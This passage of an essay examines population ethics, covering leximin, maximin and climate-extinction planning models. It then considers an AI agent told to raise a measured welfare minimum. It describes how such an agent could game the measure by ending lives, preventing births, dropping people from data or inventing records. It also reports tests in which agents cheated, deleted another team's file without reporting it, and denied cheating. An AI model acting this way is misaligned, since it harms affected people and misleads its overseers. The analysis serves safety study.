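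The philosophers Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug use the threat of extinction as an objection to the asymmetry. Meacham has several replies:

- Our reaction to extinction may come from other concerns, such as people's desire for children, a right to procreate or the value of the species.
- Deciding not to have a child also has distant effects, which may harm as many people as having one would.
- We could measure harm by expected welfare. A child who will probably have a good life then has no complaint about being born, even though there is some risk of a bad one.

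The point about distant effects applies to a couple deciding whether to have a child, but not to a planner who can prevent all births, because preventing all births would leave no later people for the decision to harm.

Expected welfare is more promising. If each of the eight billion and one children has an equal chance of being the one at −1, each has expected welfare of almost 50. But the unlucky child will still have a bad life, and it seems wrong to ignore that completely. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, argue that both actual and expected welfare matter. They combine how well a person's life goes with how well it could be expected to go, given that the person exists, and they favour distributing this combination equally. If we averaged the two numbers, the unlucky child would be at about 24.5 and have no complaint. Someone at −60 would be at about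 −5, and their complaint could still determine the choice.

Their argument covers choices that may change who exists but not how many people exist, so applying it to births goes beyond what they defend. In his reply, *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel (2017) rejects their egalitarian answer and sketches a person-affecting form of prioritarianism.

Meacham also considers a case without these complications. A deity is creating a world full of well-off people and can add two more, one extremely well off and one barely below 0. Meacham doesn't find it wrong to leave them out. Many people may agree, but a flourishing world still exists without those two. Preventing all births leaves no future people, so the verdict in that case is much harder to accept.

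Some philosophers accept that verdict. Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, concludes that, considering only a possible child's own welfare, it is morally preferable not to have children. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, instead rejects the asymmetry, arguing that nobody has defended it successfully and that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

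Some people below 0 may have no complaint. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine a man who has suffered a great deal and achieved little, but has treated others well and faced his troubles with courage. He may reasonably think that his existence is valuable despite his low welfare, and so reject a complaint that a planner makes on his behalf.

### Can it be better for someone to exist?

The case for the common-members rule assumes that Ana's absence isn't worse for her. Broome argues that it can't be, because if she had never lived, there would have been no Ana for it to be worse for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve disagree. We can talk sensibly about the further children Nelson might have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, and about how well their lives would have gone. We can then compare the two histories for the sake of such a child without claiming that a child who never exists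 has any welfare. The comparison requires only a level at which living is exactly as good for a person as never existing.

If that level is 0, Ana's absence is worse for her, and the objection to removing her becomes much simpler. But if a leximin planner gives this loss full weight, every missing person is counted on the list at 0. The result is critical-level leximin with $c = 0$, which ranks four people at 0.1 above (2, 6, 10).

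Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest that the benefit of being created may have less moral force than a benefit to someone who exists anyway. Suppose we can treat only one of two patients. Treatment would bring Fiona to a wellbeing level of 70 or Georgina to 69, and whoever goes untreated will be at 0. Fairness seems to require giving them equal chances of treatment. But if we are instead deciding which of them to create, it doesn't seem unfair to Georgina to choose Fiona outright. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve admit that they can't explain the difference.

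Leximin has no obvious way to give a benefit less weight, because it compares levels, not the sizes of gains. We could compare the people who exist in both outcomes first, and use the benefit of existing only to break ties. The world with Ana would then be better than the world without her, since Ben and Cy fare the same in both. But if we can also help Ana, there is a new circle: (2, 6, 10) is better than (6, 10) because of the tie-breaker, (6, 10) is better than (2.1, 5, 9) because Ben and Cy are better off, and (2.1, 5, 9) is better than (2, 6, 10) because Ana, the worst-off person, is better off.

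## What an optimizer told to raise the minimum would do

Economists have solved several models in which a planner chooses the size of a future generation, so we can see what some of these rules recommend when resources are limited. We have already discussed one of these, Zuber's resource model, and the full version shows why Bossert's maximin recommends having no next generation in that model.

### Zuber's two-generation model

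The current generation has a fixed size, $N$, and the next generation has $rN$ members. Each person consumes $c$ in the current generation and $d$ in the next, and the planner chooses $r$, $c$ and $d$. Let $\omega$ be the amount that each current person could consume if their generation used up the whole resource. Let $g$ be the growth in productivity between the generations, which combines regrowth of the resource with better technology. The planner's choices must satisfy

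$$c + \frac{r}{1+g}\,d \leq \omega.$$

For a given $r$, the minimum is highest when both generations consume the same amount, which is

$$c = d = \frac{1+g}{1+g+r}\,\omega.$$

This amount falls as $r$ rises, whatever the value of $g$. With $\omega$ at 10, equal consumption is:

| Growth in productivity | No next generation | Same size | Twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g=1$ (doubles) | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |
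| $g=9$ (tenfold) | 10 | 9.09 | 8.33 |
| $g=99$ (hundredfold) | 10 | 9.90 | 9.80 |

Faster growth reduces the sacrifice needed to provide for the next generation but never eliminates it, and under maximin even a tiny sacrifice is decisive. Average utilitarianism can accept the sacrifice if growth is fast enough. For one standard utility function, in which doubling consumption cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter, this requires productivity to more than quadruple.

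The result depends on the assumption that the next generation lives entirely on what the current generation leaves behind, and that its members produce nothing from their own labour alone. If each of them could produce 10 units without using the resource, the current generation could consume 10 as well, and having children would no longer lower the minimum. Maximin would then rank having a next generation and not having one equally.

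The planner also can't change $N$. If it could, and the rule counted only survivors, halving the current generation would double $\omega$ and raise the minimum from 10 to 20.

### Giving population size a weight

In the weighted version, the score is the lowest welfare multiplied by $n^\theta$, where $n$ is the total number of people in both generations. Zuber measures welfare by

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\varepsilon} - 1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

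so a person who consumes 1 unit is at the neutral level. A higher $\varepsilon$ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The utilitarian planner uses the same weight but multiplies it by average welfare instead of the lowest.

The utilitarian planner chooses to have children at a lower level of resources than the egalitarian planner does. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.1, $g$ at 1 and square-root weights ($\theta = 0.5$), the utilitarian chooses a next generation once $\omega$ is above about 1.9, and the egalitarian only once it is above about 2.6. Between those levels, the current generation has enough resources to give children lives worth living, but the egalitarian planner chooses to have none.

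It would be natural to guess that the utilitarian always chooses more people, but this is false. Zuber finds that with $\varepsilon$ at 1.1 and $g$ at 1, the egalitarian chooses slightly more when $\omega$ is 50 or 100 and $\theta$ is roughly between 0.2 and 0.8. Solving the model for $\theta = 0.5$ gives:

| | Egalitarian, $\omega=10$ | Utilitarian, $\omega=10$ | Egalitarian, $\omega=100$ | Utilitarian, $\omega=100$ |
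|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of next generation, relative to current | 2.65 | 2.68 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| Consumption now | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Consumption in next generation | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The two planners treat the current generation very differently but choose almost the same number of births. So in this model, the number of births depends far more on the weight given to population size than on the priority given to the worst-off.

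The weight also changes how the egalitarian planner uses wealth. When the resource is ten times as large, everyone's consumption rises only from 4.3 to 5.9, and most of the extra resource goes to creating more people. With these parameters, consumption never exceeds about 6.2, however large the resource. If $\theta$ is 1, the limit is about 2.6, not far above the neutral consumption of 1. Without the weight, the planner would create no children and give each current person a consumption of 100.

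### When parents want children

Spiegel's *Rawlsian optimal population size* (1993) studies a maximin planner in a model where parents, unlike anyone in Zuber's model, care whether there is a next generation. Each parent divides a fixed amount of resources between their own consumption and their children's. The parent's welfare depends on their own consumption, the number of children and how well off each child is.

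If families left to themselves would have children who are at least as well off as their parents, the parent is the worst-off person. The parent's choice already makes the parent as well off as possible, so the planner has no reason to interfere. Parents' wish for children therefore makes a next generation worth having under maximin, which no feature of the unweighted resource model could do.

The planner does interfere if the children would be worse off than their parents. It then raises each child's consumption, which makes children more expensive. Under Spiegel's assumptions about parents' preferences, this lowers the best number of children. The planner can do this by subsidizing children's consumption and taxing each child. Subsidizing education and health would also work, because it makes parents spend more on each child and have fewer. Spiegel notes that the planner could instead limit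 births by decree or, in extreme cases, sterilize potential parents.

In this model, the policy helps the children who are born, since each gets more. But the planner achieves this partly by reducing the number of births. The children who are never born would have had lives worth living, because Spiegel assumes that nobody's welfare is negative.

Spiegel also considers a planner who counts the unborn. If living is better than never being born, the unborn are the least advantaged group, so maximin requires that they be born until the world is full of people just above starvation. Spiegel avoids this result by counting only actual people. Critical-level leximin with $c$ at 0 leads to a similar result.

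### Climate catastrophe

A planner can also affect the number of future people by changing the risk that humanity dies out. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) compares climate policies that reduce consumption now but lower this risk. Instead of leximin, it uses a family of utilitarian rules with one parameter for inequality aversion, $\eta$, and another for population size, $\beta$. If $N$ is the number of people who ever live, the score is $N^\beta$ times average welfare, so $\beta = 0$ gives average utilitarianism and $\beta = 1$ gives total utilitarianism.

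An earlier version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017), sets out the design in detail:

1. A climate-economy model calculates consumption and temperature for three emission paths: business as usual, a path that limits warming to 3°C, and one that limits it to 2°C.
2. Extinction has a probability of 0.1% a year, plus an amount $b$ for every degree of warming above 1°C.
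3. The rule calculates the expected score of each path, taking into account when extinction might occur.

If warming stayed at 2°C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving that century would be 82% with $b$ at 0.001 and 33% with $b$ at 0.01. If climate had no effect, the chance would be 90%. The planner chooses only how likely later generations are to exist, not how many people are born in each generation.

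These are the best policies when inequality aversion is fairly high ($\eta = 3$):

| Added annual risk per degree, $b$ | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | business as usual | business as usual | business as usual |
| 0.0000001 | business as usual | 3°C | 2°C |
| 0.000001 | business as usual | 2°C | 2°C |
| 0.00001 | 3°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 0.0001 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |

When $\beta$ is 0, high inequality aversion makes the rule behave rather like maximin. The model assumes that technology keeps improving, so the present generation, which would have to pay for the policy, is the poorest. Reducing the risk of extinction mainly adds richer generations, which barely raise the average when inequality aversion is high. The planner therefore protects the present generation's consumption unless the climate has a larger effect on the risk.

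Even a small weight on population size can change this. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the number of people who ever live raises the score by only 7% if average welfare stays the same. But when $b$ is 0.000001, that weight is enough to move the best policy from business as usual to the 2°C path.

High inequality aversion is part of the reason. Suppose $\eta$ is 3 and a consumption of 1 is neutral. Welfare is then 0.495 at a consumption of 10 and about 0.494 at a consumption of 9, so a 10% cut in consumption lowers welfare by almost nothing. An additional generation living well above the neutral level adds nearly as much welfare as a much richer one. If population size has even a small weight, the gain from having more people can outweigh the loss from the policy.

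*When opposites attract*, a draft by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, replaces the three paths with 250 carbon budgets, which are limits on total carbon emissions between 2015 and 2250. In their model, when $\eta$ is 3 and $b$ is only 0.0000001, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 cuts the best budget from 5,000 to under 1,600 billion tonnes of CO₂, which reduces warming from more than 3°C to close to 2°C. When $b$ is between 0.001 and 0.01, the tightest budget, 400 billion tonnes, is best for every combination of ethical parameters they try. But if $b$ is 0.1, future generations are so unlikely to exist that the planner loosens the budget and lets the present generation consume more.

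The published version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), treats the catastrophe as a sharp fall in population and consumption instead of certain extinction. It finds that strict policies are best when inequality aversion is low or high, and that the weight on population size has almost no effect at these extremes. When inequality aversion is high, the catastrophe counts for more because the people who live through it are poor.

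The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because nobody has data to estimate $b$ and the draft describes its calibration as illustrative. The difference between the results for $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$ is more informative because it comes from the structure of the rule.

A strict maximin planner would accept a higher risk of extinction than any planner in these studies. As long as the present generation remained the poorest, extinction would leave the minimum unchanged, while any cost of avoiding it would lower the minimum. The planner would therefore reject the policy however high the risk was. The planner would support it only if later generations would otherwise be poorer than people are now.

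### Three ways to raise a measured minimum

The planners in these models can choose only among a few numbers. An artificial agent with the same objective might have many more options. Suppose a city puts an agent in charge of its clinics, housing and benefits, and the agent's objective is to raise the lowest welfare score among residents. It could do this by helping the worst-off residents, but there are also three ways to raise the score without helping anyone:

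- **Ending lives.** The agent could withhold treatment from a resident with a low score. This works if the score covers only people who are still alive.
- **Preventing births.** The agent could refuse fertility treatment or family housing to couples whose children would probably have low scores.
- **Dropping people from the count.** The agent could tighten the definition of a resident, make the survey hard for homeless people to answer, or pay badly off people to move away.

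These options may also be easier than helping. If a thousand residents are at 2 and everyone else is at 6 or more, raising the minimum to 6 by helping takes 4 units of welfare for each of the thousand. Redefining "resident" to exclude them might take an afternoon. An agent that looks for the easiest way to reach a target has no reason to help them instead unless its objective or a constraint distinguishes the two plans.

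Dropping people from the count differs from the other two because it doesn't have to change anyone's life. The rules would all rank it as neutral if we applied them to people's actual welfare. But an agent can only use the data it has, and once Ana is missing from it, the list (2, 6, 10) becomes (6, 10).

### How the rules rank these actions

The table below applies the main rules to Ana, Ben and Cy. The first row uses their yearly welfare, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other rows use their lifetime welfare, which is 2, 6 and 10. In the first column, somebody kills Ana when her lifetime welfare has reached 1.5, and nobody gains. In the second, she is never born. In the third, her life is unchanged but she is missing from the data, and the rule is applied as if the remaining list were complete. In the last, lifetime welfare falls to 0.1 for all three so that a million more people can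 live at 0.1.

| Rule | Ending Ana's life | Preventing Ana's life | Dropping Ana from the data | Creating a million barely good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive leximin, people alive each year | favours | favours | favours | opposes |
| Bossert's maximin or naive leximin | opposes | favours | favours | opposes |
| Critical-level leximin, $c=0$ | opposes | opposes | opposes | favours |
| Critical-level leximin, $c=4$ | opposes | favours | favours | opposes |
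| Critical-level leximin, interval from 0 to 4 | opposes | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Population-adjusted maximin, square-root weights | opposes | favours | favours | favours |
| Population-adjusted maximin, bounded weights (factor 0.9) | opposes | favours | favours | opposes |
| Rank-discounting, $\beta=0.9$, $c=0$ | opposes | opposes | opposes | opposes |
| Sufficientarian rule, $\theta=-50$, $\alpha=0$ | opposes | opposes | opposes | favours |
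| Common-members rule | opposes | ignores | ignores | opposes |

Rank-discounting is the only rule here that rejects all four actions, but adding one unaffected person at 100 would reverse its verdicts on preventing Ana's life and dropping her from the data. Critical-level leximin with $c = 4$ is also less safe than its last entry suggests, because it would favour the same trade at 4.1.

The second and third columns are identical because the rule receives the same list, (6, 10), whether Ana was never born or is only missing from the data. No formula that uses only this list can distinguish the two cases. A designer who wants to permit one and forbid the other has to give the agent other information, such as an independent count of residents.

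The rules that rank dropping Ana as worse do so because her life is worth living. With $c$ at 0, critical-level leximin counts a missing person as having welfare 0, which is below Ana's actual 2. If she were at −1, 0 would be higher than her actual welfare, and the rule would rank losing her from the data as an improvement. The agent would then gain most by failing to count the people with the worst lives.

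To counter the incentive to remove people who already exist, the designer can fix a list of names before the agent starts and give anyone who later goes missing the lowest possible score. Losing track of somebody then never raises the minimum. However, a resident who moves away happily also gets the lowest score. The method also doesn't cover births, because a person who has not been born can't be on the list.

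An agent could also add invented residents to the data. Under naive leximin, they never improve the score. Under critical-level leximin, any invented resident above $c$ improves it, as does any at or above a positive minimum under square-root weights. An agent following a rule that rewards creating barely good lives could therefore raise its score with less effort by creating only the records.

### Users who leave

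People can also drop out of the data without any agent intending it. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues studied badly served users who leave a system and so no longer count toward its loss, a measure of how badly it performs.

Suppose a speech recognizer has 1,000 users. It gets 5% of words wrong for 900 of them and 30% for the other 100, perhaps because of their accent. The average error is 7.5%. If the 100 give up on it, the average error falls to 5% and the error for the worst-served group falls from 30% to 5%, even though nobody gets better service than before.

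Suppose the company tests two updates and keeps the one with the lower error for the worst-served group a month later. The first update reduces the error for the 100 users from 30% to 25%, and they stay. The second raises it to 40%, and they all leave. The company sees 25% for the first and 5% for the second, so it keeps the update that drove people away. The mistake is larger here than it would be if the company measured the average, which would improve only from 7% to 5%.

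This is the same step as removing Ana from (2, 6, 10), except that the users who leave still exist and may be worse off for leaving. A company could avoid the mistake by continuing to count the users it had at the start, as whole-life accounting does with people who die.

### Max-min objectives in preference learning

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Combining the judgments of many people raises the question of whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on pooled labels already applies an implicit rule for combining preferences. It lists MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, among the methods that make the rule more explicit.

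The motive is close to that of leximin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging over different preferences systematically leaves minority groups with models that fit them less well. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who learn a separate reward for each party and then train one policy for all of them. One of their objectives is egalitarian.

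*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a minimax objective, which makes the worst case as good as possible. The worst case here is a preference rather than a person. A preference is a set of weights on the model's objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless, and the method looks for a model that does well for every set of weights.

The paper proves that averaging can neglect a small region of difficult preferences. Suppose one model has no loss for 90% of preferences and a loss of 1 for the other 10%, while a second has a loss of 0.5 for all of them. The first model has the lower average loss, 0.1 compared with 0.5, but minimax favours the second because its largest loss is 0.5 rather than 1.

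In all of this work, the set over which the method takes the minimum or the average stays fixed during training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses all possible weights, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* uses fixed clusters of people, and Zhong and colleagues use the parties whose comparisons have already been collected. These objectives are closer to leximin for a fixed population, and they don't create the incentive to remove the worst-off because a model can't improve its score by making a difficult preference disappear.

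The incentive could return if developers repeated the process. Some users leave between rounds of training and no longer supply comparisons. The population is fixed within each round, but the model from one round helps determine the next round's population. A developer who chose models by the minimum in the next round would face the same problem as the company with the speech recognizer.

Changing the groups could have a similar effect. Suppose 100 people have an average satisfaction of 2 and another 900 have an average of 6. If the system merges the two groups, the lowest group average rises from 2 to 5.6, even though what each person receives stays the same. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* leaves methods that adapt the clusters for future work. If a max-min objective could influence how such a method merges clusters, the method would need protection against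 merges of this kind.

### Do agents take such shortcuts?

There is good evidence that some current agents exploit loopholes in the tasks people give them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

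One case Faisal describes resembles our problem. An agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Free space rose, as the task required, but the deletion harmed people whose needs the measure left out.

Such behaviour may also be hard to discover by asking the optimizer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

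This evidence supports the claim that an agent might drop people from the data, since that would be a way of cheating on a measure. It is less relevant to births, because an agent that follows naive leximin and prevents Ana's life isn't cheating. The rule ranks (6, 10) above (2, 6, 10), so a model with a cheating rate of 0% could still prevent her life, and a more faithful optimizer would do so more reliably.

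The large differences between models also show that agents don't take every available shortcut. A model trained to respect people's lives and rights might refuse to remove anyone, even if doing so would score better on its objective. The training would then protect Ana, even though the rule would still rank the world without her higher.

Deleting a file is also very different from reducing a population. The tests cover cheating on ordinary tasks, not what agents do when told to raise the welfare of the worst-off. So the argument that an optimizer would remove people to raise the minimum is based on the logic of the rule, not on an observed case.
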